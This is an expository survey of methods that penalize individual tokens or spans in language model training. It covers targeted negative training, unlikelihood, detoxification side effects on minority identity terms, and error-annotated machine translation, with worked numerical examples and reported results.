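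One version of the method minimizes the divergence of the model from a fixed target. Its first training step changes each logit by the difference (target probability minus current probability) multiplied by the step size. With a step size of 1, the logits change by −0.60 for Sydney, +0.45 for Melbourne, +0.12 for Canberra and +0.03 for Perth. An unlikelihood step makes exactly the same changes, so the first step is less novel than it appears from the target.

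The two methods diverge from the second step onward because the target stays fixed. As Melbourne's probability approaches 0.75, the upward push on it weakens, and it would reverse if the probability passed 0.75. Unlikelihood has no target that would limit the increase in this way. Canberra's probability is pushed up until it reaches 0.20. After three steps it is 0.112, compared with 0.092 under unlikelihood.

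The unchanged targets at unmarked positions address the other risk, that a penalty in one context spreads to another. If "The Opera House is in Sydney" appears among the training outputs, its target trains the model to keep its probability for "Sydney" there. This protects only contexts that resemble the model's outputs on the chosen task, so a model that learns from geography answers has no direct protection when it writes fiction.

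The method also needs marks that account for the model writing from left to right. If a summary has "New York" where the article has "New Jersey", only "York" deserves a penalty. Zhang and colleagues simplified this by marking every token of a bad phrase, which is reasonable if good replacements start with a different token. Researchers have also trained translation models on errors that annotators marked in a similar way.

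### Invented names and toxic replies

Zhang and colleagues tested the method mainly on T5-base, a model with 220 million parameters. For the first task, they trained it to summarize news articles. A program searched each summary for names of people, places and other entities and marked any that didn't occur in the article. It found at least one in 21.3 percent of the summaries. This is only an approximate test for invented facts, because it also marks correct names that the article omits.

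For the second task, the same kind of model learned to reply to online comments. A classifier trained on annotated comments marked toxic words and phrases, and found them in 8.2 percent of the replies. The classifier was rough, with an F1 score of 66 out of 100. F1 combines the share of toxic spans it found with the share of its marks that were right.

The researchers compared their method with negative likelihood and unlikelihood, each combined with ordinary training on the unmarked tokens. They tried penalty weights from 0.0001 to 10,000. The table compares models that reduced the fault by at least three quarters. BLEU measures the overlap in word sequences between the outputs before and after the update, and 100 means they are identical.

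| Task and training | Outputs with the fault | BLEU against old outputs | Word repeats | Stray "??" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, before the update | 21.3% | 100 | 76 | 0 |
| Negative likelihood | 3.1% | 32.8 | 1,297 | 92 |
| Unlikelihood | 3.4% | 50.3 | 127 | 324 |
| Target at marked tokens only | 3.7% | 49.2 | 99 | 67 |
| Replies, before the update | 8.2% | 100 | 16 | 4 |
| Negative likelihood | 1.8% | 13.6 | 287 | 136 |
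| Unlikelihood | 1.7% | 37.1 | 23 | 1,122 |
| Target at marked tokens only | 1.9% | 39.2 | 23 | 1 |
| Target at every position | 1.0% | 60.2 | 21 | 3 |

Both older losses removed the fault, but the models acquired new ones because the freed probability went to other unwanted tokens. In the paper's text, Zhang and colleagues report that negative likelihood increased word repeats 17-fold in summaries and 38-fold in replies, and that unlikelihood put a stray "??" in the middle of 1.1 and 5.4 percent of outputs. The counts in their table match the 17-fold increase, but they imply an increase of only about 18-fold for replies, and 324 stray marks among some 11,300 summaries is closer to 3 percent.

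In the rows labeled "marked tokens only", the model was trained with the new target where the annotator found a fault and with ordinary training everywhere else, as in the older losses. In the replies, this reduced the stray marks from 1,122 to 1, so specifying a replacement distribution at the marked tokens prevented the gibberish. Similarity to the old outputs hardly improved until the unmarked tokens also had the original distribution as their target, which preserved the model's behavior.

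Even the best methods changed far more outputs than necessary. Only 8.2 percent of the replies contained a marked word, so a perfect update would have left about 92 percent unchanged. At this level of reduction, the most conservative version left 40 percent unchanged, compared with 20 percent for unlikelihood and 2 percent for negative likelihood. A perfect update would have left 79 percent of the summaries unchanged, but the best method, unlikelihood, left only 8 percent unchanged.

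On summaries, the versions of the new method with a target at every position preserved the most text, but they had trouble achieving the largest reductions in the fault, and none of them appears in the paper's comparison at a 75 percent reduction. The researchers repeated the summary experiment on a one-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM 2. There the new method gave the better tradeoff for reductions of up to half. For larger reductions, the older losses kept the outputs more similar, though with many more obvious defects.

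Training on the model's own marked outputs mattered too. When the researchers used marked comments written by people in the reply task, all methods disturbed the model more, though the new one still did better than the older losses.

Discarding the bad examples was less effective. Zhang and colleagues removed every training example with an unsupported name and trained a new summarizer on the rest. Unsupported names still appeared in 9.4 percent of its summaries, and its BLEU score against the existing summarizer's outputs was 35.9. Training the existing summarizer further on the filtered data lowered the rate only to 13.6 percent.

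These experiments provide the clearest evidence on the last of the four checks. Unpenalized text changed a lot, though less with explicit targets. They also provide some evidence on whether the fault declined when it was worded differently. The test articles were new, so a learned list of forbidden names is unlikely to explain a drop from 21 to 4 percent on them. But a summarizer could achieve the same drop by avoiding names. Similarity to the old output can't distinguish a summary with the right name from one with no name, so the experiments don't show what replaced the invented names. For the replies, the same classifier marked the training outputs and graded the results, so a model that learned to use insults the classifier misses would have scored well. Zhang and colleagues didn't test whether the model still used the penalized words where they were legitimate.

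### Words for minority groups

This last omission matters because earlier attempts to make models less toxic had also made them worse at handling harmless text about minorities. Zhang and colleagues cite two 2021 studies of this problem as part of their motivation, though neither study involved a penalty on tokens.

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) filtered web documents using scores from Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier, and trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on what remained. The strictest filter removed 78 percent of the documents. Because it removed whole documents, it could discard pages of ordinary text over one hostile passage.

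Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, tried four detoxification methods on GPT-2. One trained the model further on harmless comments. Two others steered each word choice during generation, using either a toxicity classifier or a second language model. The last generated ten outputs and kept the least toxic.

All of these methods reduced toxicity. Picking the least toxic of ten finished outputs leaves the model's word-by-word predictions unchanged, but the other methods made the models worse at predicting harmless text, especially tweets that mentioned minority identities or were written in African-American English. With classifier steering, perplexity rose by a factor of 2.1 on harmless tweets in what the researchers call White-Aligned English, and by a factor of 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities with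 words such as "gay" or "Muslim". When Xu and colleagues strengthened the second steering method, perplexity on African-American English went from about three times that on White-Aligned English to almost 400 times.

Welbl and colleagues found the same pattern in a model trained without the filtered documents. The unfiltered model predicted text about female and male actors equally well, but the filtered model was worse at predicting text about the women. Among the ethnic groups they tested, text about Hispanic Americans was the easiest for the unfiltered model to predict, and filtering worsened predictions for that group the most.

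Xu and colleagues trace the damage to the toxicity labels. People direct many hateful comments at minorities, so words for those groups occur unusually often in toxic text. Annotators unfamiliar with African-American English also mistake it for rudeness. A classifier trained on these labels treats identity words as signs of toxicity, although they only correlate with it, and the language model learns the same error.

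Welbl and colleagues found that, among the outputs Perspective API flagged as toxic, the share containing the word "gay" rose from 4.1 percent to 30.2 percent after the strictest filtering. The filtered model produced far fewer flagged outputs overall, and with most of the real insults gone, false alarms made up more of what remained. The rise therefore doesn't mean that the model wrote about gay people seven times as often. One of the researchers read 50 of the continuations and judged 32 percent to be false positives, 34 percent unclear and 34 percent toxic. Further training against the same classifier would increasingly have penalized mentions of gay people.

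Welbl and colleagues also proved how little of this damage may show in a model's average prediction quality. They considered a filter that checks finished outputs and accepts each rejected type with some small probability ε. Such a filter can divide a document's probability by at most 1/ε, so its log-probability falls by at most −ln ε. Over n tokens, the loss per token rises by no more than

(−ln ε) / n

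If ε is one in a hundred million and a document has 1,000 tokens, the bound is 0.018. A filter could therefore block almost every text that mentions women and still barely change the average loss. This means a small rise in loss for one group doesn't rule out bias, though a large rise is evidence of it.

A token-level penalty could avoid some of this harm. In a hateful comment about Muslims, an annotator can mark the insult and leave the word "Muslims" alone, while a document filter removes both. This helps only if the marks are accurate. Zhang and colleagues' classifier was trained on the same collection of online comments that Xu and colleagues used, but with marked spans instead of one label per comment. Their paper reports no separate results for text about minorities, so it is unclear whether marking spans protected such text.

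### Learning from bad text without penalizing it

A model can also learn which text is bad without being trained against it. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) used conditional training to do this. A classifier scores every sentence in the training data, and the trainer puts a "good" or "bad" marker in front of each one. The model then learns to predict all the sentences in the ordinary way. When someone uses the model, the prompt begins with the "good" marker.

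The researchers trained small models with 124 million parameters from scratch on 3.3 billion tokens. The models' outputs had an average toxicity score of 0.0141 with ordinary training and 0.0011 with conditional training. The conditional model also did slightly better on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, but its outputs were less diverse.

Korbak and colleagues applied unlikelihood training to the same data, penalizing every token of the bad sentences. It sharply reduced toxicity and resisted hostile prompts better than any other method, but the model's accuracy on LAMBADA was very low. The method also penalizes words like "the" and "of", and it penalizes predictable words most, which probably explains much of the low accuracy. On two other tasks, avoiding personal information and following a Python style guide, it reduced violations only slightly.

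Conditional training doesn't remove the problem with identity words. Suppose a classifier labels 5 percent of all sentences as bad, but 20 percent of those containing the word "gay". The word is then about 16 percent rarer among the good sentences than in the full collection (0.80/0.95 ≈ 0.84). A model that learns the data perfectly will reproduce that lower rate after the "good" marker. Deleting the bad sentences would reduce the word's frequency by the same amount, but with markers the model still learns grammar and facts from those sentences. Xu and colleagues predicted that models trained with such markers would show the same kind of bias as the methods they tested.

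Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, proposed SLUNG, a method that works on individual tokens. Risky tokens stay in the text, and the model reads them as context for later tokens. The main version excludes the risky tokens from the loss, so the model isn't trained to predict an insult. It is still trained to predict the harmless reply that follows, which requires some understanding of the insult. A second version applies an unlikelihood penalty to the risky tokens.

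The researchers tested both versions by further training OLMo 1B, an open model whose original data contained little toxic text. About 5 percent of the new data came from Reddit documents that had failed a toxicity filter. Both versions wrote far less toxic text than a model trained on the same documents in the ordinary way. A simple classifier was also better at recognizing toxic comments from their internal states, so the models had learned about toxicity without learning to produce it.

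The penalty, unlike the omission, made the model worse at predicting harmless Reddit text. Perplexity was 17.41 after ordinary training on everything, 17.14 when the risky tokens had no loss, and 17.91 when they had an unlikelihood penalty. Wang and colleagues suspect that the penalty pushed the model away from Reddit's style in general. They had already restricted the penalty to sentences that the classifier was almost certain about, because penalizing the doubtful ones slightly worsened the model.

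In a second experiment, the researchers trained OLMo 1B on answers about fictional authors and treated the authors' names as risky tokens. They then asked the model questions about the authors that included their names.

| Training | Answers containing a name | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 3.5% |
| Ordinary | 34.3% | 28.2% |
| No loss on names | 4.1% | 20.8% |
| Unlikelihood on names | 1.5% | 22.3% |

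When the trained models were asked what a writer named Roshni Rahman is best known for, they began with "She is best known for" and gave the right genre. They could connect facts to the name in the question, but avoided writing the name themselves.

The names almost disappeared even without a penalty, probably because ordinary training continued on all the other words, including pronouns and openings that don't use a name. This raised the probability of those words in similar contexts and, through the softmax, lowered the probability of names. A model can therefore learn to avoid a word that nobody penalized. Here the training was meant to have that effect, and the replacement was harmless, but repeating a name from the question would have been legitimate too. The same mechanism could make a model less likely to write "Muslim" if a classifier kept removing that word from the loss.

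### Faults too rare to sample

A trainer can mark only the faults that appear in the sampled outputs. If a model insults its user once in a million outputs, a few thousand samples will almost certainly contain no example. Reinforcement learning has the same difficulty, even with a separate toxicity reward for each sentence. As training succeeds, bad outputs become rarer, and the model receives fewer direct penalties for them.

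Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, addressed this with a second language model that learns to produce the first model's bad outputs. If p(s) is the probability of an output s under the first model and r(s) is its reward, the second model aims for a distribution proportional to

p(s) × exp(−β r(s))

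The first factor favors outputs that the model might write, and the second favors bad ones. With β equal to 2, for example, an output with a reward of −5 gets about 22,000 times the weight of one with a reward of 0. If outputs with a reward of −5 had a total probability of 1 in 10,000 and all others had a reward of 0, the bad outputs would make up 69 percent of the new distribution. The second model only approximates this distribution, so the trainer reweights its samples to correct for the difference. Training then lowers the log-probability of the bad samples, alongside ordinary reinforcement learning on the first model's outputs.

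In a small test, the researchers trained DistilGPT2 on the single prompt "This man is a" and limited its output to two tokens, which let them compute the exact probability of producing a word from a list of mostly swear words. Standard reinforcement learning quickly lowered this probability and then stalled, while the new method kept lowering it with almost the same average reward.

They also trained models of 135 million and about 1 billion parameters on 20,000 prompts. With the new method, both models reached better tradeoffs between average performance and the rate of very bad outputs than with standard methods. They also appeared to resist an automated attack better, though that test used only ten prompts. Every method used the same number of samples, so the new method made half as many updates to the main model. This made little difference because the models had nearly stopped improving.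 In settings where they were still learning, standard training with more updates did better.

The method improves the search for faults, but its credit assignment is crude because it penalizes the likelihood of the whole output, so harmless words in a bad answer lose probability too. It also penalizes improbable text, which tends to raise the probability of the most likely alternative, as penalizing "Perth" did for "Sydney". This is harmless if the usual answer is polite. The two larger experiments used the same reward model to guide training and to identify bad outputs in the evaluation. The researchers did not separately test whether the models still used the penalized words in harmless contexts.

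## Penalizing marked errors in translations

In the experiments on insults and invented names, programs marked the faults, often incorrectly. Machine translation has better marks because professional translators have, since 2020, annotated outputs of systems entered in the yearly Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) competition. They mark the span of each error, its type, such as mistranslation or grammar, and its severity. Their scheme, Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), usually counts a minor error as 1 point and a major one as 5. These annotations cover only seven translation directions, according to Juraska, Domhan and colleagues in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (2025), but they make translation the best-documented test of penalties on single words and phrases.

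The source sentence also determines what the translation must include. A summarizer can leave out a name, but a translation model that does so has made another error, which MQM classifies as an omission.

### Highlighted phrases and marked errors

The first experiments rewarded good phrases without penalizing errors. *Learning from Chunk-based Feedback in Neural Machine Translation* (Petrushkov, Khadivi and Matusov, 2018) simulated users who highlight the correct part of a translation. A program compared each output with a human translation and highlighted the longest run of words they shared. Training raised the probability of the highlighted words and ignored the rest.

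Training with highlighted errors raised the BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human translation, from 32.7 to 38.8 on English-to-Spanish shopping text. Training on the same outputs without any feedback gave 35.6, and the best feedback on whole sentences gave 36.2. The gain depended on accurate highlighting. BLEU was 38.1 when a tenth of the highlighting was wrong, and 35.6, the same as without feedback, when half of it was wrong.

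*Correct Me If You Can* (Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler, 2020) replaced the simulation with ten people, most of them translation students, who marked errors in German translations of TED talks. Training used about 1,000 marked sentences and multiplied the log-probability of each unmarked word by +0.5 and of each marked word by −0.5. The negative weight is the negative likelihood penalty at half strength.

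| Training | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Before | 23.9 |
| Random marks | 24.1 |
| Human marks, marked words ignored | 24.4 |
| Human marks, marked words penalized | 24.6 |
| Full corrections | 24.6 |

The penalty itself added 0.2 points, a small but statistically significant gain. Marking errors was still more efficient than correcting sentences, which took about five times as long and gave the same BLEU score.

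The students often disagreed, even about how much of a sentence was wrong. Their agreement was 0.20 for marks and 0.54 for corrections, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance. When the same person marked a sentence twice, the agreement was 0.52. The students also couldn't mark a missing word, since there was nothing to click on.

### Penalizing a span as a unit

*Learning from Others' Mistakes* (Zhang, Dadkhahi and colleagues, 2024) used the professional WMT annotations in a method called Training with Annotations. Lily Zhang had also led the earlier work on Targeted Negative Training. The newer method sets no target distribution and addresses a different problem, which is that often only part of a marked phrase is wrong.

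In Zhang and colleagues' example, a model writes "a blessing in disguise" where the correct translation is "a blessing in adversity". The annotator marks "disguise", which the model writes as two tokens, "dis" and "guise". Only "dis" is an error, because "guise" is the right continuation once the model has written "dis". A model that learns to avoid "guise" after "dis" can no longer spell "disguise".

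The method therefore applies one unlikelihood loss to the whole span:

−|w| log(1 − p_span)

Here w is the severity weight and p_span is the probability of the span, the product of its tokens' probabilities. To see what this does to a single token, take the derivative with respect to the logit of the marked token at position t, whose probability is p_t. A step of size η changes that logit by

−η |w| × p_span / (1 − p_span) × (1 − p_t)

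Of the factors after η, only the last differs between tokens in the span, and it is close to zero for a token the model was nearly certain to write. Suppose "dis" has a probability of 0.50 and "guise" has a probability of 0.98 after "dis". The table shows how far a step of size 1 with a severity weight of 1 lowers each logit, first for these values and then for a model that already gives "dis" a probability of only 0.01.

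| Loss | "dis" at 0.50 | "guise" after it | "dis" at 0.01 | "guise" after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikelihood on each token | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.98 |
| Negative likelihood | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Unlikelihood on the span | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.0002 |

As in any marked phrase, ordinary unlikelihood pushes hardest against the predictable token, which here is not the error, while negative likelihood pushes hardest against the surprising one, however rare the error is. The span loss divides its push among the tokens in the same proportions as negative likelihood, but the push weakens as the error becomes rare.

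Fading matters a great deal when the marked translations come from other systems, as they did here, because many of the marked errors are ones the model in training would never make. Negative likelihood still penalizes them, which can mainly make another token more likely, as the penalty on "Perth" did with "Sydney". Zhang and colleagues got worse translations when they replaced unlikelihood with negative likelihood.

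The formula pushes down hardest on the least certain token, which works for "disguise" but can fail when a different token is at fault. If the faulty token has a probability of 0.95 and a harmless token after it has 0.40, the harmless one is pushed down twelve times as hard. Training can then make the span improbable, and the loss small, without removing the error. Other training examples can correct this by raising the harmless token's probability where it belongs, so how blame is divided depends on the whole dataset as well as the single span.

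Long spans get little training because a product of many probabilities is small. If a one-token error has probability 0.8, its logit falls by 0.8. If the error is ten tokens long and each token has probability 0.8, each token's logit falls by only 0.024.

### The text after an error

Most of a flawed translation is unmarked, but Zhang and colleagues train on this unmarked text in the ordinary way only up to the first error. Unmarked text after that error contributes nothing to the loss.

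A later word may be correct only because of the mistake before it, as "guise" is correct after a mistaken "dis". In German, a wrong noun can require a different article or ending further on, and an annotator who has marked the noun has no reason to mark the ending. Rewarding words that depend on an error would train the model to continue its errors smoothly. Some annotators of mathematical solutions similarly label steps only up to the first wrong one.

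The rule discards a lot of text. A 30-word translation with an error at the fifth word provides only four words of positive training. Petrushkov and colleagues found that text after an error can be useful. Their method rewarded correct phrases anywhere in a translation, and it performed only slightly worse when they replaced all the other words with random ones. But they had checked each rewarded phrase against a human translation. In the WMT data, the only evidence that a word after an error is correct is that an annotator did not mark it.

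### Results for Training with Annotations

Zhang and colleagues trained models with 602 million parameters to translate English to German and Chinese to English, using about 28,000 and 31,000 annotated outputs respectively. They scored the models' translations with MetricX, a neural network that predicts a translation's MQM score. Lower scores are better, and a score of 4 corresponds roughly to four minor errors.

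| English to German | MetricX |
|---|---|
| Before training | 4.203 |
| DPO | 3.792 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 3.573 |
| Training with Annotations | 2.944 |

Plain fine-tuning treats the outputs as examples to imitate, errors included. It accounts for half of the total improvement, probably because many outputs came from systems better than the model in training. The annotations account for the other half. In ablations, removing either the span penalty or the rule about later text worsened the English-to-German result.

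DPO, which penalizes the entire worse translation, did worse than plain fine-tuning when trained on pairs built from the same data. Fine-tuning only on the better outputs was a stronger baseline, but Training with Annotations outperformed that too. Its advantage was smaller for Chinese-to-English translation.

MetricX was trained on professional annotations of the same kind, so its scores may somewhat overstate how good readers would find the translations of a model trained on such annotations.

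### When a program marks the errors

A model can learn only so much from other systems' mistakes. As it improves, its remaining errors are increasingly particular to it, and few appear in the old data. Each new version would therefore need its own outputs marked. Professionals are too slow and expensive to do this during training, so a program would have to do it.

Zhang and colleagues found this to be a bottleneck. The automatic annotator they examined had a character-level F1 of 19.14 out of 100 against human marks. If it marks about as many characters as a human does, then the human did not mark about four in five of the characters it marks. Judging by the experiment with wrongly highlighted words, marks of that quality should be nearly useless.

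Later work made little progress by this measure. Juraska and colleagues at Google trained a model with 27 billion parameters to mark errors. It averaged 20.27 on the 2024 WMT annotations, slightly below the 20.46 of an older system called xCOMET. For Japanese to Chinese, the same Google model without any special training did better than both. Even a version trained on the test annotations for that language pair reached only 37.09 on them. The researchers attribute the difficulty partly to the annotators, whose habits vary by year and language.

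A low score therefore doesn't necessarily mean the program is bad at finding errors. In *Is Human Annotation Necessary?*, Lyu, Song and Qu (2026) cite evidence that human annotators agree with one another only about as well as they agree with machines. They then trained an error marker without human labels. A language model marked each translation 256 times, and they kept the set of marks that agreed best with the others. After three rounds of training on such labels, the model's F1 against human marks was 57.7, compared with 45.4 for the same model trained in the same way on human labels. These values aren't comparable with the 19.14 because they were calculated differently. By this method, xCOMET scores 30.2. Lyu and colleagues did not use the marker to train a translation model.

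In *Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings*, Ramos, Almeida and colleagues (2024) trained translation models on automatic error marks, which were useful despite their low accuracy. A version of xCOMET marked errors in the models' own translations, and reinforcement learning used the marks as a reward for each token, so the feedback stayed on each model's current mistakes. The method is cruder within a span than Training with Annotations because every token in a span gets the same reward. For example, "dis" and "guise" are rewarded equally when they are in the same span.

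Tower, a translation model with 7 billion parameters, scored 72.2 on COMET22, another learned metric, after ordinary fine-tuning, 72.7 with one xCOMET reward per sentence and 74.7 with a reward for each token. Two professional translators also compared translations produced with the two kinds of reward. They rated them about equally on short texts translated by another model. On Tower's translations of newer texts, including longer ones, the token-level version averaged 82.6 out of 100, 2.3 points more than the sentence-level one, and its lead was clearer on long texts. Token-level rewards add less on short texts because a single score for a ten-word sentence already roughly locates the problem.

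Noisy marks may work here because the marking mistakes partly cancel out. If a program marks harmless words more or less at random, each of those words also appears unmarked in many other translations, while the program marks real translation errors repeatedly. A systematic mistake, such as always marking a certain correct idiom, would not cancel out.

The choice of reward values mattered as much as the error marks. Ramos and colleagues compared several reward scales for English-to-French translation, using xCOMET as the evaluator. Ordinary fine-tuning scored 91.07.

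| Correct | Minor error | Major error | Critical error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 92.17 |
| −1 | −2 | −4 | −8 | 91.33 |
| 0 | −1 | −5 | −25 | 91.01 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 90.90 |
| 25 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 84.58 |

On the best-performing scale, even a critical error gets a positive reward. Training can still lower the error's probability, because a reward of 1 gives a negative advantage when the expected reward is 8. The researchers attribute the scale's performance to the gradual steps between its values. The standard MQM weights, which jump from −5 to −25, did no better than ordinary fine-tuning.

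### Supplying a replacement

In *Enhancing Machine Translation with Self-Supervised Preference Data*, Sun, Gao and colleagues (2025) had the model correct its own marked errors. The model translates a sentence, marks the errors with an explanation and a suggested change, and then writes a corrected version. The researchers train it with DPO on the original and corrected translations, together with some ordinary training on the corrected one.

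This also narrows the penalty, because DPO compares the log-probabilities of the two versions, and the terms for words before the first change are identical and cancel. After the first change, the prefixes differ, so even unchanged words affect the comparison. *MT-RewardTree* (2025) likewise builds its preference pairs from two translations that share a prefix.

For a 14-billion-parameter model translating from Chinese to English, one round raised the xCOMET score from 90.4 to 92.4, above GPT-4o's 91.5. A second round added only 0.3, which the researchers attribute to the error marker having barely improved and having trouble finding the subtler errors in better translations. The method is less self-supervised than its title suggests, because the model first learned to mark errors from human MQM annotations, for which GPT-4o had written corrections.

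Sun and colleagues also tested an alternative pipeline in which xCOMET marked the errors and a second model corrected them. It had the best xCOMET score, 92.9, but scored lower than their own method on the other two metrics, which suggests that it had learned to produce translations that xCOMET scores highly.

Corrections can also go out of date. Amazon has many human corrections of translations by older systems, but its current model translates better than most of the corrected versions. Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues (2026) found in *StalePO* that the corrections stayed close to the old systems' wording but still reflected one useful preference from Amazon's style guide, which asks for conversational Hindi instead of formal, Sanskrit-derived words.

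The loss pushes down the probability of both the old output and its correction, with more weight on the old output. Neither is a good example to imitate, so two further terms control where the probability goes instead. One penalizes the model if its own earlier translation of the sentence becomes less likely. The other measures the KL divergence from the original model at every token, much as Targeted Negative Training keeps the original distribution as its target.

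Without those terms, penalizing the marked errors barely increased the share of translations that passed seven quality checks, as judged by a language model.

| Training, English to Hindi | Change in share passing all checks |
|---|---|
| Imitating the corrections | +1.8 points |
| DPO | −0.4 |
| Downward push alone | +0.6 |
| Downward push and anchor | +7.4 |
| Downward push, anchor and per-token KL | +14.9 |

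Professional translators confirmed the result on a sample of 2,000, with a gain of 13.8 points. For Turkish, where the corrections had not been filtered for style, the judge found a gain of 4.6 points. This method penalizes whole sentences, so it tests how well training controls where the freed probability goes more than how precisely it assigns blame.

### Translation under the four checks

The reported experiments don't test whether the model still uses "disguise" where it is correct, which would require translating sentences for which "a blessing in disguise" is the right translation. Losing a few idioms would hardly change the average MetricX score.

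The Hindi experiment provides indirect, unfavorable evidence. Style improved by 20.9 points according to the language model and 15.9 according to the translators, while accuracy fell by 5.4 and 3.5 points, respectively. Dhaipule and colleagues report that the model simplified where it should not have. The translators traced most of the loss to minor untranslated passages, as one would expect if the model had learned to prefer borrowed English words to formal Hindi ones and used them too often. This resembles a lexical aversion, though it covers a whole register instead of a single word.

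There is better evidence on whether penalizing an error reduces the same kind of error in other phrases. *Training with Annotations* used other systems' errors to improve a model's translations of new sentences, so the improvement can't have come merely from memorizing forbidden phrases. But a single quality score doesn't show which kinds of errors became rarer. Counting errors by type before and after training would show whether penalized mistranslations, for example, also declined in phrases that nobody had marked.

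Translation offers the strongest evidence so far on what replaces a penalized token. The model's MetricX score improved by 1.26 points, which would not have happened if the model had replaced each marked error with another error or dropped the difficult phrase. Juraska and colleagues explain that MetricX's training data includes artificial examples of incomplete translations so that it recognizes omissions. The replacements must therefore have been better on average, although plain fine-tuning contributed to this and supplied many of the right words.

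Training with Annotations also changed text that it did not penalize. It raises the probability of the text before each error and does nothing to preserve the rest. Ramos and colleagues' English-to-French model scored 60.1 on chrF, which measures overlap with a human translation in short runs of characters, compared with 67.6 after ordinary fine-tuning. Its score on the word-based BLEU metric was one point higher. The cause is not established, but the researchers suggest that the training favored whole tokens over characters. The choice of penalty values is unlikely to be the cause, because the chrF score fell by a similar amount under all five reward scales.

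## Span-level rewards learned from human feedback

Few tasks have professional annotations like those for translation. Trainers more often ask ordinary workers to judge a model's responses, then train a reward model on those judgments.

The usual judgment is a comparison, in which a worker reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. As Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain, the reward model gives each response a score r, and the trainer assumes that workers pick A over B with probability

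exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the workers' choices. A lead of one point corresponds to a 73 percent chance of being chosen. As with logits, the probabilities depend only on the difference between scores.

When a worker compares two responses, they judge each as a whole. If one contains a false sentence but explains the subject better, their choice combines the error and the better explanation into a single preference. The reward model can learn which sentence mattered only from similar sentences in many other comparisons.

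In 2020, after OpenAI had trained a summarizer on such comparisons, a forum contributor called this approach needlessly indirect. A reader who sees "Paris, the capital of Canada" wants the word "Canada" to be less likely at that point. The contributor proposed collecting such marks directly, then raising the probability of tokens marked good and lowering the probability of tokens marked bad, but left the exact loss open. Marks also cover only the texts people have read, whereas a reward model trained on them can score new text from the language model.

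### Three kinds of error

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, trained reward models on such marks. Their workers read answers to factual questions, along with the passages the answers were supposed to draw on, and marked the errors. The researchers trained one reward model for each type of error:

- irrelevance, repetition or incoherence, scored for each part of a sentence between commas or semicolons
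- false or unverifiable facts, scored for each sentence
- missing information, scored for the whole answer

Workers who marked the same answer often disagreed about exactly where an error began and ended. They agreed reasonably well on whether a sentence contained a false statement, so the researchers scored whole sentences. Missing information, like an omission in a translation, has no location in the text.

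Workers took about six minutes to mark the errors in one answer, the same time they took to compare four answers to the same question in pairs. Writing a good answer took about 15 minutes. Reward models also learned more easily from the marks. The model trained on overall preferences picked the workers' choice in only 57.2 percent of pairs, where guessing would give 50 percent, while the model for missing information reached 70.9 percent.

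The first two reward models give +1 for a passage without an error and −1 for one with an error. The researchers multiplied the relevance and completeness rewards by 0.3 and the factual reward by 0.5. In their example, a model answers a question about boiling water. It first says, "It takes longer for water to boil at high altitudes", which is false, and then correctly explains that water boils at a lower temperature there. The first sentence gets +0.3 for relevance and −0.5 for factuality. The second gets +0.3 for relevance and +0.5 for factuality, and the whole answer gets +0.3 for completeness. A preference model might give the entire answer a single score of −0.35.

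### From the full stop to the faulty word

Each reward applies at the last token of the passage it covers, so the penalty for the false sentence falls on the full stop, even though the faulty word is "longer".

The training algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), can move the blame to the tokens responsible. It trains another network, the value model, to predict how much reward is still to come after each prefix. A token's advantage depends on how this prediction changes when the language model writes the token.

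Suppose that after "It takes" the model is equally likely to continue with "longer" or with "less time". An accurate value model then predicts a factual reward of 0 for the sentence. Once the model has written "longer", the prediction drops to −0.5, and PPO counts this drop against "longer". The value model has already predicted the penalty when it arrives at the full stop, so PPO does not penalize the full stop.

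PPO also passes part of each drop back to earlier tokens, typically shrinking it by about 5 percent per token. The word "takes" therefore gets −0.475 when "longer" follows and +0.475 when "less" follows, and the two cancel on average. All of this depends on the value model's accuracy, and Wu and colleagues did not measure which tokens were blamed in practice.

### One reward or several

Their first experiment varies only where the reward is given. They trained GPT-2 to continue web text without toxic language, using Perspective API, a toxicity classifier, as the reward model. In one version, the reward was 1 minus the toxicity of the finished text. In the other, each sentence's reward was the toxicity of the text before it minus the toxicity of the text including it. These differences add up to the initial toxicity minus the final toxicity, because the intermediate scores cancel. For a given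 prompt, the two totals therefore differ only by a constant and rank continuations in the same order.

| Training | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.192 | 9.58 |
| One reward per text | 0.130 | 11.75 |
| One reward per sentence | 0.081 | 9.77 |

The toxicity column gives the highest score among four samples for each prompt, averaged over prompts, and the perplexity comes from a larger GPT-2. Rewards for each sentence reduced toxicity nearly twice as much as a single reward for the whole output, with almost no loss of fluency. The outputs had at most 48 tokens, so dividing them into even a few sentences helped. But the researchers used the same classifier to compute the rewards and to measure toxicity in the results. Its false alarms on words such as "gay" would have become penalties, and the researchers report no separate results for text that mentions minorities.

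In the second experiment, the researchers trained a model to answer questions, using 1,000 human answers for ordinary training and about 2,800 marked answers for the reward models. Workers who marked new answers found fewer false statements with the three separate rewards than with a single preference reward. They also found fewer irrelevant or repetitive passages. The preference reward had made such passages more common than they were before reinforcement learning. In comparisons of completeness, the separate rewards won 19.5 percent, lost 9.5 percent and tied the rest.

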